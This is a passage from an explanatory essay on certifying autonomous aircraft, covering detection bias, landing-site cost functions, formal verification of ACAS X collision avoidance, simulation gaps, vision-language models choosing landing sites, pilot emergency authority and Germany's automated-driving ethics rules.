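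An aircraft can also distribute risk unfairly by detecting some people less reliably than others. If a landing camera misses 2% of adults and 6% of children, a child in a field is three times as likely as an adult to go undetected, even if the aircraft's ranking of harms treats all people alike. EASA's bias requirement would cover this, since the bias reduces safety.

Equal error rates are a poor goal by themselves, because a developer could achieve them by making the camera miss 6% of adults too. A better camera might miss 1% of adults and 4% of children. Both groups would be safer, and the gap would shrink from four percentage points to three, but children would be four times as likely as adults to be missed, up from three times. An examiner would have to specify whether the difference or the ratio matters.

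Loera Ponce, Mercado-Ravell and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Assessment for Autonomous Landing in Urban Environments using Semantic Segmentation*, trained an emergency landing system on 400 aerial photographs with labels for 23 classes, such as grass, cars and people. Labels that identify someone only as a person can't be used to measure whether the system overlooks children or wheelchair users more often than others.

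Small groups need deliberate attention in testing. If a test set shows 1,000 standing adults and 50 wheelchair users, and a camera misses 20 of the adults and one of the wheelchair users, its miss rate is 2% for both groups. Missing one more wheelchair user would double that group's rate to 4%. The test set needs many more images of wheelchair users before anyone can judge whether the camera is fair to them.

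### What emergency planners put in their cost functions

Software that plans an emergency landing usually scores each option, and the weights in the score determine whom it protects. Loera Ponce and colleagues assigned their own risk levels to what the camera sees, with grass at 0, paved areas at 1, roofs at 2 and windows at 3. The levels account for possible damage to property, the drone and people. In Fisher's forced landing, the car park beside the school and the empty road are both paved, so they would receive the same level except where the camera saw cars or people. The levels don't account for people who might walk out of the school a minute later.

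Tekaslan and Atkins (2026), in *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning*, designed a planner for a small aircraft that loses its engine near Washington, D.C. It scores six airfields and selects the highest:

| What raises an airfield's score | Weight |
|---|---|
| More spare height for reaching it | 0.50 |
| No commercial traffic | 0.15 |
| Not a military airfield | 0.15 |
| A stronger headwind | 0.10 |
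| A longer and wider runway | 0.05 |

Avoiding a commercial airport counts for as much as wind and runway size together. The number of people living around the airfield has no weight at this stage.

Population matters only when the planner chooses a path to the selected airfield, and even then it has little influence. The planner measures exposure to air traffic in seconds and adds it up along the path, so the total can become large, while the term for people on the ground always lies between 0 and 1 before weighting. Tekaslan and Atkins acknowledge that air traffic therefore tends to dominate, and that ground risk affects the search only when the risk from traffic is negligible.

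Giving priority to air traffic may well be right, since a collision with an airliner could kill far more people than a light aircraft crashing on a house. But here the priority comes partly from the units of measurement, not from any estimate of deaths. The planner also had to be fast. It took 2.9 seconds on average when it considered only airspace risk, whereas a version that found optimal paths took minutes. The designers have published their code, so others can inspect and challenge the weights, which a passenger or resident could not do with a secret commercial planner.

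Designers can make some trade-offs visible by keeping different harms separate. *Evolutionary Biparty Multiobjective UAV Path Planning* (2026) treats deaths, property damage and noise as separate objectives when planning drone routes. Software of this kind can offer several routes that balance these harms differently, and a person then has to choose between them.

### What proofs and tests can settle

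Some fairness requirements are precise enough to prove, others need tests, and some have to be decided first:

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the planner ever enter a closed zone or exceed a stated noise limit? | Proof, using a model of the aircraft and its noise |
| Do operators who file identical requests receive identical treatment? | Proof about the rule for allocating airspace |
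| Does the camera miss children more often than adults? | Scenario tests with enough people in each group |
| Do forced landings cluster in particular districts? | Scenario tests with realistic faults and population data |
| How high should the cap on individual risk be? | Policy choice |
| How many extra deaths overall are acceptable to protect the most exposed? | Policy choice |
| Which groups must have equal error rates? | Policy choice |

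*Certified Learning-Enabled Noise-Aware Motion Planning for Urban Air Mobility* (2025), one example of work on the first question, argues that air taxis must account for noise when planning a route in order to comply with limits set by the communities they fly over.

Compliance with a yearly cap on individual risk is hard to prove for one aircraft, because a person's risk depends on all the aircraft that fly overhead. Suppose the cap is one in a million, and five companies fly over the same street, each exposing every resident to a yearly risk of 0.3 in a million. Each company can prove that it stays below the cap, but together they expose each resident to a risk of 1.5 in a million. Only an authority that counts all the flights can enforce the cap.

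### Leaving fairness to route approval and planning law

The best defence of safety-only certification is that a type certificate covers a design that may fly anywhere, so the examiner cannot know which streets it will fly over. The authority that approves routes does know, and a planning authority can also consult residents and weigh noise against jobs. European rules already divide the work this way. SORA excludes environmental protection and privacy, but EASA notes that national authorities may consider further harms, including disruption of a community, when they authorise flights. Member states can also designate geographical zones to protect sensitive places.

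Blom and Jiang describe how planning law dealt with aviation risk around Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. The authorities demolished all housing where the individual risk exceeded 1 in 100,000 a year. Where it exceeded 1 in a million, they banned new housing but let existing homes stay under a waiver. The same policy would be very disruptive around a drone depot. In the model with 10 deliveries per person per year and 120,000 residents, about 240 people would have to move and about 23,000 would need a waiver. Blom and Jiang would much rather require more reliable drones than restrict housing.

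Decisions about regular noise, access and cumulative risk therefore belong in route approval. Route approval is much less suited to dealing with a camera that fails to detect children, because the aircraft has that fault on every route and only someone with access to the design can test for it.

An emergency landing planner that minimises expected deaths on each flight will keep choosing the same site if it is the emptiest within reach. Suppose a city has a million drone flights a year and one in 100,000 ends in a forced landing. If one playing field is the best site for all of them, ten drones a year will land there. Each choice is sensible on its own, but together they turn the field into an emergency landing ground that nobody approved. The city could close the field or demand a different ranking of sites, but only if the manufacturer discloses the ranking before the flights begin.

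## Whether proofs and simulations can replace flight experience

Even after a manufacturer has disclosed how its aircraft ranks landing sites, an authority needs evidence that the aircraft will choose well in flight. A long record of good choices would be the most direct evidence, but no fleet could build one in time. Proofs and simulations can replace much of that record if their assumptions hold in flight.

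### A thousand years of flying

Suppose an aircraft type flies T hours without a catastrophic failure. If failures happen at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of a clean record is e^(−λT). Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would make such a record less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−λT) to 0.05 gives:

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ T

Showing that a failure happens less than once in a billion flight hours takes three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would need a thousand years to do this. If one failure occurred, they would need nearly 1,600 years.

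Conventional certification avoids this problem by multiplying the failure rates of independent parts. Showing that one part fails less than once in 100,000 hours takes only 300,000 hours without a failure, which a hundred aircraft could log in a year. Multiplying doesn't work for a bad rule about where to land, because every aircraft carries the same rule.

Ethical dilemmas are even harder to learn about from experience because they are so rare. Suppose one flight hour in 100,000 ends in a forced landing, and one forced landing in ten offers only bad landing sites. A fleet of a thousand aircraft would face three such dilemmas a year. To show that the software chooses badly in fewer than 1% of them, the manufacturer would need 300 good choices in a row, which would take a century.

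People may also disagree about which choices were good. With 15 of the 300 choices in dispute, the upper bound on the rate of bad choices would be 1% if all 15 counted as good and about 8% if they all counted as bad. More flying would not settle the dispute. Accident records also don't show what would have happened if an aircraft that landed on a road had landed in a field instead.

### What the ACAS X proofs cover

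Collision avoidance is a good test of what proof can contribute, because everyone agrees on the goal. ACAS X takes its climb and descend instructions from a huge table of scores. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked that table while the system was still in development:

1. **Safe regions.** For each instruction, they worked out the positions and speeds from which a pilot who obeys will avoid a near-collision.
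2. **Proof.** They used a theorem prover to confirm that these regions are safe, treating the aircraft's motion as continuous.
3. **Comparison.** They compared the regions with the table's instruction at each of its roughly 649 billion points.

With a pilot who takes three seconds to respond, 97.7% of the points were "safe or unresolvable". At the other 2.3%, or about 15 billion points, a different instruction would have been provably safe.

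Neither percentage is an accident rate. The 97.7% includes positions from which no available instruction was provably safe. The proof assumes that the pilot follows the first instruction forever, so the 2.3% includes cases that the real system would correct a few seconds later. The table's points are also closer together where aircraft are in more danger, so the percentages can't be read as shares of flights.

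The counterexamples were still useful. In one, an aircraft is climbing towards another that is descending from 1,200 feet above, and the two would have passed safely. ACAS X tells the pilot of the climbing aircraft not to climb. The aircraft levels off, and about 20 seconds later the two nearly collide. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving it.

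The proof assumes that both aircraft's positions and speeds are known perfectly and that neither aircraft turns. It also covers only the points in the table. In flight, ACAS X blends the scores of neighbouring points, so an instruction can have the best score between points even if it is not the best at any of them.

Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, relaxed the assumption about the other aircraft by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. They proved that, from a safe region, the first pilot always has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision, provided the other aircraft's acceleration stays within a stated limit. The proof shows that an escape exists, but not that ACAS X will recommend it. They considered it infeasible to verify the system directly because that would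 involve at least half a trillion cases.

### When neural networks replace the table

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, gives instructions to turn left or right. The table it uses to choose them was so large that researchers proposed compressing it a thousandfold into 45 neural networks. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove an early prototype safe under the favorable assumptions that sensors are perfect, the aircraft obeys instantly, and the intruder flies straight.

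One study of neural networks for collision avoidance started from every possible near-collision and worked backwards one second at a time to find the earlier positions that could have led there. It rounded the networks' inputs, for example to the nearest step on a 500-foot grid, to keep the number of cases finite. The search found failures within about a minute, and these also occurred in the original networks without rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back into that path.

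That case shows a weakness in the risk ratio. A system can prevent many more collisions than it causes and still steer some aircraft into collisions they would otherwise have avoided.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded version safe for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (305 to 366 metres per second). This is faster than airliners cruise, so the result is of little use for certifying delivery drones.

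Random simulation was much worse than the backward search at finding these failures. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulated encounters in which the aircraft were closing vertically, and only about seven ended in a near-collision. The fastest aircraft in those seven was flying at 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a failure at 964.

Other networks have done better under narrower conditions. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) reports safety proofs for networks inspired by ACAS X when the aircraft's movements stay within set bounds, and potentially unsafe encounters when those bounds are relaxed. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) reports thousands of counterexamples, but some may be false alarms because the test required a network to switch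 from one instruction to another at an exact point, which no network can do every time.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, reused the proved safe regions to check networks that issue climb or descend instructions to an aircraft. Their guarantee has no time limit, while most earlier methods covered only a short period. For an intruder in level flight, they checked eight cases, one for each previous instruction. Two were safe, and the other six each contained between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. In one counterexample, the network issued the pilot an instruction to climb and then reversed it, causing a near-collision six seconds later. When the intruder could climb or descend, the two cases that had been safe also had counterexamples.

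Mathematical checking can find faults in a learned system that sampling would almost certainly miss, but it has produced few unconditional guarantees. The ethical proofs of 2013 provide weaker assurance, because they too depend on accurate information and people also disagree about which property to prove.

### How well simulated flights predict real ones

*Validating Drone Trust Testing in Navigation Deviation Cases in Simulation* (2023) gives practical reasons for using simulation. Real tests are slow and costly, and a crash can end the programme. But simulated results are informative only if the simulator resembles the world in the ways that affect the result. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026), a survey of drones that follow spoken or written directions, identifies three main differences between simulation and reality: camera images, drone motion, and the complexity of the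 surroundings. It reports that skills learned in simulation often fail to transfer to real drones.

*LiDAR-based drone navigation with reinforcement learning* (2023) describes a drone that learned to avoid trees in simulation and then flew in a real forest chosen to resemble the simulated one. It completed 13 of 25 flights (52%) without hitting a tree, and in seven more it hit one and carried on. Its heavy wooden frame left it with little spare thrust, which may explain part of the result. With so few flights, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 72%.

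*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey about cars, points out that a mismatch between simulation and reality can distort the judgement of whether a set of tests was thorough enough, as well as individual results. For example, if simulated pedestrians never run, a thousand successful landings among them don't show whether the aircraft can land safely near running children.

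Developers can measure the gap between simulation and real flight by repeating some of the simulated tests in the air. *Coupled Requirements-driven Testing of CPS* (2024) proposes doing this for small drones by correlating the records of matching simulated and real flights. The statistical limit then applies to the simulator's accuracy. If a company repeated 60 simulated landings in the air and every verdict matched, the simulator could still be wrong about as many as 1 landing in 20, since 3 ÷ 60 = 5%. Simulating more landings without repeating them in the air would not reduce that figure.

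Nobody can repeat an ethical dilemma with real children on the ground. A partial solution is to combine flight tests with simulation, as car developers do when they drive a real vehicle among virtual traffic. A real drone could descend over an empty field while its software receives images of simulated people. This would test the drone's movements and timing, but not whether its camera can pick out a child in long grass.

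### Errors that each method missed

Proof and simulation can check each other. The Liverpool group did this in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues) for an agent that flies an unmanned aircraft from one airport to another. They checked the agent against 23 properties drawn from the Rules of the Air and from interviews with experts about good airmanship.

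One rule forbids flying within 500 feet of another aircraft. The group's original model could not express this, because it contained alerts such as "aircraft approaching" but no distances. They therefore built a more detailed model of a head-on encounter and compared it with a flight simulator:

| Version | Closest distance between the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Detailed model, with instant turns | 1,129 feet |
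| Flight simulator | 820 feet |
| Detailed model, with gradual turns | 929 feet |

The model overstated the separation by 309 feet because its aircraft changed direction instantly. The agent complied with the 500-foot rule in every version. But in a tighter encounter, the same error could have hidden a breach, because a modelled distance of 700 feet would have meant a real one of about 390.

The model checker found a fault that the simulated flights had missed. The agent received a fuel reading at three points in its journey but deleted the old reading at only two. It could therefore hold two different fuel levels at once and approve a route it lacked the fuel to complete. The simulated aircraft always carried plenty of fuel, so the fault had no effect in those flights.

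Adding realism also narrowed the range of situations covered. The simple model let alerts arrive in any combination, while the detailed one covered a single head-on encounter with different sensor ranges. Webster and colleagues suggest using several models with different levels of detail. Their work assumed accurate sensors. The flight simulator was itself a model, so the remaining difference of 109 feet is between two calculations and could be larger or smaller in a real aircraft.

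### When a vision-language model picks the site

The Liverpool agent has plans that an engineer can read. A vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in text, has no such plans, but it can assess scenes that nobody wrote a rule for. Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Drones that Think on their Feet*, used such models to choose emergency landing sites in a simulated city:

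1. **Find.** Conventional vision software estimates depth from the drone's downward camera and cuts out up to five pictures of flat surfaces.
2. **Rank.** The model ranks the pictures and explains its ranking. Its instructions require a flat surface that is clear of people and obstructions.
3. **Move.** Ordinary flight software takes the drone above the first choice.
4. **Confirm.** The model looks at a close-up and either approves the landing or rejects it. A rejection starts a new round, up to a limit of ten.

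In two prepared scenes, each with a clear roof and a cluttered one, OpenAI's GPT-5 landed safely every time. The researchers then started the drone from 20 points spread across the city, where the right answer was less obvious:

| Outcome with GPT-5 | Runs |
|---|---|
| Safe landing on an open roof | 15 |
| Landing on a roof crowded with air-conditioning equipment | 2 |
| Landing on a highway | 2 |
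| No decision after ten rounds, so a forced landing | 1 |

The success rate was 75%, but with only 20 runs the true rate could plausibly be between 51% and 91%. These are 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do better. The failures still show what an examiner would have to test.

In one run, the model repeatedly chose a highway as its landing site, and whenever the road was empty it noted the risk of oncoming traffic. Twice a vehicle appeared as the drone approached, and the model correctly called off the landing. On the fifth attempt the road happened to clear as the drone arrived, and the drone landed. The final landing alone does not show how much the outcome depended on luck.

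In the run that timed out, the model mistook pipes on a clear roof for two birds and refused to land. Ortiz and colleagues describe this as protecting the birds, but the model's written explanation also mentions the danger of a collision with the rotors, so it is hard to tell whether the refusal was meant to protect the birds or the drone.

Small changes in the input could also reverse a result. InternVL 2.5, a model that runs on a local computer, picked the correct roof in every trial with tightly cropped pictures. When the researchers widened the margin around each surface by 40%, it failed every trial in one of the two scenes. A test with one camera setting may therefore be poor evidence of how a model will perform with another.

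Speed matters too. GPT-5 took an average of 26 seconds to respond, and each round needs two responses. A safe landing took 2.2 rounds on average, so the drone would spend almost two minutes waiting for answers, which might be too long if a motor is failing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash took under four seconds per response.

The experiment tested whether landings were safe, but not how the model weighs one person's risk against another's. The model is instructed to choose the site with the lowest risk when none is perfectly safe, but the instructions don't specify whose risk counts. Cropping makes this worse because it can remove relevant surroundings. In Fisher's forced landing, a close picture of the car park might show only empty tarmac and leave out the school.

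### Building the case in layers

No single kind of evidence is enough, so a manufacturer would have to combine several. It could prove properties of the software that chooses between sites, simulate the perception that informs it, and monitor the aircraft in service.

| Part of the case | What the evidence can show | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the decision software | The software follows the stated ranking in every modelled situation | Whether the ranking is acceptable, and whether the aircraft's beliefs are true |
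| Simulation of perception, with some tests repeated in the air | How often the aircraft misjudges a site | People, objects and weather that the simulator lacks |
| Monitoring in service | Whether the aircraft stays within its tested conditions, and how it performs there | The first accident of each kind, and emergencies with no safe backup |

The combination can turn an impossible amount of flying into a manageable amount of testing. Suppose forced landings happen once in 100,000 flight hours, perception misjudges the site in one landing in 1,000, and a run-time assurance monitor misses one such mistake in 100. The rate of bad landings is then:

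10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is within the limit for catastrophic failures. By the 3 ÷ T rule, demonstrating the three figures would take about 300,000 flight hours, 3,000 landings and 300 deliberate mistakes, all without a failure. The landings could not all be simulated, because even if 60 real flights matched the simulation, its error rate could still be as high as 5%. But a small drone could make several thousand real landings at a test site, which is far more practical than flying three billion hours in service.

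This result would not hold if the camera and the monitor could fail from the same cause. If one forced landing in 100 happens in fog that makes both fail, those landings alone produce a rate of 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the limit. Results averaged across different weather conditions could hide this.

If a vision-language model makes the final choice, the first layer is missing. The largest neural networks that Teuber and colleagues had verified contained 270 neurons, while vision-language models commonly have billions of weights. Designers could restore the first layer by having the model only describe each site (for example, "empty road, school on the left") and letting a rule-based agent choose.

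### When the aircraft changes after approval

All this evidence concerns the aircraft and its surroundings as they were when the evidence was gathered. Fisher, Collins and colleagues observe in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that certification often assumes a finite list of hazards that engineers can identify beforehand and that will not change during the system's life. They expect both an autonomous system and its environment to drift from the conditions under which the system was approved.

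One proposal is for the aircraft to carry two descriptions, one of how its parts should behave and one of the limits within which the authority approved it. Software would compare these with what is happening. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, the aircraft can stop relying on it or alert its operator. A sensor that reports on time but gives wrong readings is harder to detect. The aircraft would detect when it was leaving the approved limits and try to keep the situation from getting worse, but it would not renew its own certificate.

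Software updates affect each kind of evidence differently. The Liverpool group fixed the fuel fault by adding one instruction and rechecked the affected property in about two hours. Proofs can sometimes carry over to a new version. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), for example, transfers an ACAS X safety proof from one formulation of the safe region to an equivalent one. A company can rerun its simulations overnight, but a new camera would require new real flights to compare the simulations with.

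Flight experience transfers to new software less well than proofs or simulations do, because a clean record applies only to the version that flew. If a company updates its landing software every three months, a thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year collect 750,000 hours on each version. Even without a single failure, that is not enough to establish a failure rate below 1 in 250,000 hours. An authority could accept older hours for parts that had not changed, but retraining a neural network may change every part of it. If a model runs on another company's servers, its supplier could also replace it without the aircraft manufacturer changing anything.

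The surroundings can also change while the software stays the same. If a warehouse beside an approved landing site becomes a school, the sensors may still work and the proofs may still be valid, but the aircraft would need an updated map, and somebody would have to be responsible for supplying it.

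## When following the rules and acting rightly come apart

Proofs, simulations and flight records measure an aircraft's behaviour against some standard. The law is the obvious standard because it already exists and applies to every operator. Obeying it is usually right, but not always, and a human pilot has a legal power to deal with the exceptions.

### Lawful, unlawful, right and wrong

A delivery drone flying under the FAA's proposed Part 108 could find itself in any of four situations:

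| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Lawful** | It gives way to a helicopter that broadcasts its position. | Its camera detects a helicopter that is not broadcasting. The drone has right of way, so it holds its course and the helicopter has to swerve. |
| **Unlawful** | It climbs above its 400-foot limit for a few seconds, because nothing else will prevent a collision. | It takes a short cut over an open-air concert to save battery power. |

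A drone could follow the law and still act wrongly under a disputed proposal that would sometimes make crewed aircraft give way to drones if the crewed aircraft do not broadcast their position. AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes* covers the proposal. Pilot Institute, a US training company, notes that some of these crewed aircraft would be flying legally, for instance after an equipment failure or on a police mission with permission not to broadcast.

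A broader duty might still make the drone's conduct unlawful. ICAO's *Annex 2*, the international rules of the air, forbids flying so negligently or recklessly as to endanger other people. Duties like this reduce the number of cases in which conduct is lawful but wrong, but engineers can't program an aircraft to avoid recklessness until someone has decided what counts as reckless.

The distinction between following the rules and acting rightly affects how an examiner should read test results. Suppose one version of the software breaks a rule in 40 of 1,000 simulated emergencies, and 30 of those violations prevent a collision. Another version never breaks a rule and has 30 collisions. An examiner who counted only violations would give the second version a perfect score.

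Counting only injuries has the opposite weakness. A drone that regularly took short cuts over concerts would look faultless until it hit someone.

### The pilot's power to break rules

The US version of the power is section 91.3 of the aviation regulations, which eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* gives in full. It has three parts:

- The pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and has final authority over it.
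- In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any of the general operating rules "to the extent required to meet that emergency".
- The pilot must send the FAA a written report of the deviation if the agency asks for one.

Under the international equivalent in Annex 2, the pilot in command is responsible for following the rules of the air, even when someone else is handling the controls. The pilot may depart from them when this is "absolutely necessary in the interests of safety". This is a demanding test of necessity but, unlike the US rule, it does not mention an emergency. Under both rules, a person must judge whether the conditions apply, and neither rule specifies whose safety comes first.

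Under the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), a pilot who uses emergency authority to deviate from an air traffic control clearance must notify controllers as soon as possible and obtain an amended clearance. The controllers can then move other aircraft out of the way.

Remote pilots of small drones have the same power under eCFR's *§ 107.21 In-flight emergency*, although the FAA originally planned to withhold it. Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.21 In-flight emergency* reproduces the agency's reasoning. The FAA had assumed that small drones are so manoeuvrable and easy to land that their pilots would never need to break a rule. Commenters on the draft gave counterexamples. In one, a drone is about to hit another aircraft, but moving sideways would take it over people and moving up or down would break other limits. The FAA accepted the objection and added its own example, in which a crewed aircraft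 approaches from below and the drone cannot land without risking a collision.

The FAA also told remote pilots that they must always give human life priority and must sacrifice the drone if it begins to endanger people. The agency has therefore already issued a short ethical ranking, though for human pilots. It declined to prescribe particular responses because the safest action may differ between the countryside and a city. Losing the radio link, for example, may be an emergency if the drone could hit someone but not if the area is empty.

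### What is lost without a pilot

An autonomous aircraft has nobody on board who can use emergency authority to deviate from the rules. A person on the ground can use it only if the link works and there is enough time. The FAA evidently expects some deviations under its proposed Part 108, since operators would have to report emergency ones within ten days, according to Pilot Institute. To get a certificate, today's remote pilots have to pass a test that covers emergency authority. But the staff overseeing Part 108 flights would not need a pilot certificate, according to the FAA's fact sheet.

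Removing the pilot removes someone who can notice that a rule does not fit the situation, even if nobody anticipated the mismatch. It can also remove a legal protection. Section 91.3 makes it lawful for a pilot to climb above a height limit in an emergency, but if nobody holds that power, the same climb by software is a violation. A cautious company might then program its aircraft to stay below the limit even when staying there is more dangerous.

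Legislators could extend the power to break rules in an emergency to software, but the FAA's definition of an emergency is hard to apply to software. According to Rupprecht Law, an emergency must be unexpected and unforeseen, and a remote pilot who expects one before take-off must delay, cancel or change the flight. A programmed exception, however, covers a situation its designer foresaw. This may be largely a matter of wording, since pilots train for engine failures and can still be surprised by one.

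### Three designs for handling rules

Designers have three basic options for an aircraft that may face a choice between breaking a rule and causing harm:

| Design | What it makes predictable | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Never break a rule | The aircraft stays within published limits | Avoidable harm, or no permitted action when every option breaks a rule |
| Break rules only in listed conditions | Which rules the aircraft may break, and when | An emergency that is missing from the list |
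| Weigh rules against harms | The method of choosing, but often not the choice | A dangerous violation caused by a wrong estimate |

Suppose a drone is flying just below its 400-foot limit when a helicopter climbs towards it. The drone can't descend safely. If it climbs it will break the height limit, and if it moves sideways it will fly over a concert, which is also forbidden. The software has these invented estimates:

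| Action | Chance of a fatal accident | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course | 2% | 2 | 0.04 |
| Climb | 0.1% | 2 | 0.002 |
| Fly over the concert | 0.01% | 1 | 0.0001 |

A drone that never breaks a rule holds its course, which is the most dangerous option. A drone with listed exceptions climbs if one of them allows it to exceed the height limit to avoid a crewed aircraft. A drone that chooses only by expected deaths flies over the concert. If its software has underestimated the risk to the crowd by a factor of 100, that route actually carries 0.01 expected deaths, five times as many as climbing.

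The designer could make the third drone more cautious by adding a penalty for each violation. With a penalty equal to 0.01 deaths, the drone still flies over the concert, because its expected deaths plus the penalty total 0.0101, compared with 0.012 for climbing and 0.04 for holding course. With a penalty of 0.05, it holds its course and accepts the highest chance of a collision. No aviation rule sets the size of the penalty. It should probably be more than a token amount, because other pilots rely on drones staying below 400 feet, and a calculation about one flight can easily omit that reliance.

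Strict compliance with the rules can also leave an aircraft with no permitted choice. In the Liverpool team's low-fuel case, all three landing options broke the 500-foot rule.

Listing exceptions to a rule prevents conflicts between following it and acting rightly when somebody has foreseen the situation, as the Liverpool team did when it rewrote a traffic rule for an erratic intruder aircraft. But the lists grow quickly, because twenty kinds of emergency can occur in 190 different pairs, and an exception that is sensible for an engine failure may be dangerous if there is also a camera fault.

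Jonathan Lovegren, head of autonomy at Wisk Aero, told Flying magazine that the company's air taxi will follow deterministic rules and that working out its responses takes a large engineering effort. His team uses the FAA's standards for pilot training to check that the system covers every function a pilot performs. Wisk also plans to have someone on the ground monitor the flight, and that person could help with situations the rules do not cover.

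Listed exceptions are the easiest of the three designs to certify without accepting obvious harm, because an authority can examine each entry and a model checker can confirm that the aircraft breaks no other rule. The designer still has to choose either strict compliance or some form of weighing as the default when no entry applies, so the list reduces the use of the other two designs but doesn't replace them.

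### Who should set the values

An exception to the rules that lets an aircraft climb but not fly over a crowd involves a value judgement, and several groups can reasonably claim the right to make that judgement.

Manufacturers know best what their aircraft can detect and do, but they have a reason to favour the passengers because they want to sell aircraft. Passengers have accepted the risk of flying and could reasonably want some influence over it, but if each could choose a setting, many would probably protect themselves. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but preferred to ride in cars that protected passengers at all costs.

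People under the flight path bear risk from a flight they didn't choose and often don't benefit from. This gives them a strong claim to be heard, but it can't give each of them a veto, because even a short city flight passes over thousands of people and any one of them could stop it.

Regulators can consult all these groups and apply one answer to every company. But their mandate is limited. The FAA considers the societal aspects of AI outside its authority, although in Europe Article 108 of the AI Act directs the aviation rules towards fundamental rights. The most defensible arrangement is for legislators or regulators to set the ranking after consulting residents, and for manufacturers to implement and disclose it. Passengers could then decide whether to fly on those terms.

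### Germany's rules for automated driving

Germany has tried something close to this for cars. Its transport ministry appointed an ethics commission of 14 members under a former constitutional judge, Udo Di Fabio. The commission published 20 rules in *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), and several of them bear directly on forced landings:

- Protecting people takes priority over protecting animals and property.
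- When an accident is unavoidable, software must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition.
- Nobody may offset one victim against another, although programming that generally reduces the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- Those who take part in creating the risk must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

The commission also concluded that designers cannot fully standardise the choice between one life and another, because the right decision depends on the actual situation. In 2021 Germany wrote some of the commission's conclusions into its road traffic law. An autonomous car must give human life the highest priority, and when it cannot avoid endangering someone, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics.

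Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had already ruled on a similar question about aircraft in 2006, when it struck down a provision that would have let the armed forces shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. It held that the state may not treat innocent passengers as mere objects for the protection of others.

In Fisher's forced landing, the commission's rules would exclude the car park if landing there endangered the children. They would not settle the choice between the field and the road, because they do not rank animals above property. If the only sites were beside a school with 200 children and an office with 200 adults, the rules would forbid choosing the office on the grounds that the people there were older.

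Many people would object to that result. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues collected about 40 million decisions from an online game about unavoidable car accidents for *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). Players strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, which agrees with the German rules, but they also strongly preferred to spare the young. Awad and colleagues warned that a government which gives children no special status should expect a strong public reaction when a car sacrifices a child, though they did not conclude that governments should follow the majority. The game offered simplified choices with known outcomes, so it is weak evidence of what people would accept from real vehicles.

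Another criticism is that the rules on numbers conflict. A designer may not offset victims against each other but may program a vehicle to injure fewer people, and in a forced landing the same line of code could do both. The commission acknowledged that its members had not fully agreed on this.

The rules are also hard to apply to probabilities, as in the earlier choice between a 1% risk of killing 50 bystanders and a 30% risk of killing two passengers. The ban on sacrificing uninvolved people seems to favour the bystanders, but it is unclear whether exposing someone to a 1% risk counts as sacrificing them. If it did, almost any flight over a town could break the rule.

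The ban on personal features is more convincing for aircraft than this criticism might suggest. Cameras are poor at estimating age from several hundred feet, and a ranking by age would treat those estimates as more precise than they are. The ban would still allow an aircraft to keep further away from wheelchair users, who need longer to move, because this precaution doesn't involve choosing between victims.

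### Separate advice on safety, ethics and regulation

If a person is supervising the aircraft, software can point out conflicts between law and ethics and leave the decision to that person. *Runtime Advocates* (Hernandez and Cleland-Huang, 2025) describes such a system, RAVEN, for drone operators in emergency response. When something important changes, such as the wind or the battery level, a language model determines which of three advisory roles are relevant, writes advice for each, and summarises it for the operator.

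The reference texts for the safety role are standards on hazards and software, and those for the regulatory role are the FAA's small-drone rules. For the ethical role, they are a European data protection principle, a transparency standard and Red Cross codes of conduct.

In one test, a drone carrying supplies has 15% of its battery left, enough for five minutes, and faces a forced landing on a neighbour's lawn. The three roles produced different advice:

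| Role | Advice |
|---|---|
| Safety | Hurry the delivery or land safely, and quickly find a valid landing place that avoids property conflicts |
| Ethics | Record nothing over the private property, and keep watching for people who need help |
| Regulation | Stay strictly clear of the restricted property during the final approach, and watch the battery |

If the lawn is the only place within reach, the operator cannot follow both the safety advice, which is mainly about landing in time, and the regulatory advice, which is mainly about staying off the lawn. The advice does not establish which should take priority. Landing on an empty lawn would probably be unlawful but right. The emergency power might not make the landing lawful, because that power covers the FAA's drone rules and trespass is generally a matter of state law.

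The ethical advice is narrow. Hernandez and Cleland-Huang summarise it as a concern about trespassing, but it is about cameras and people in need. It does not compare the lawn with any other site or mention anyone the landing might hurt.

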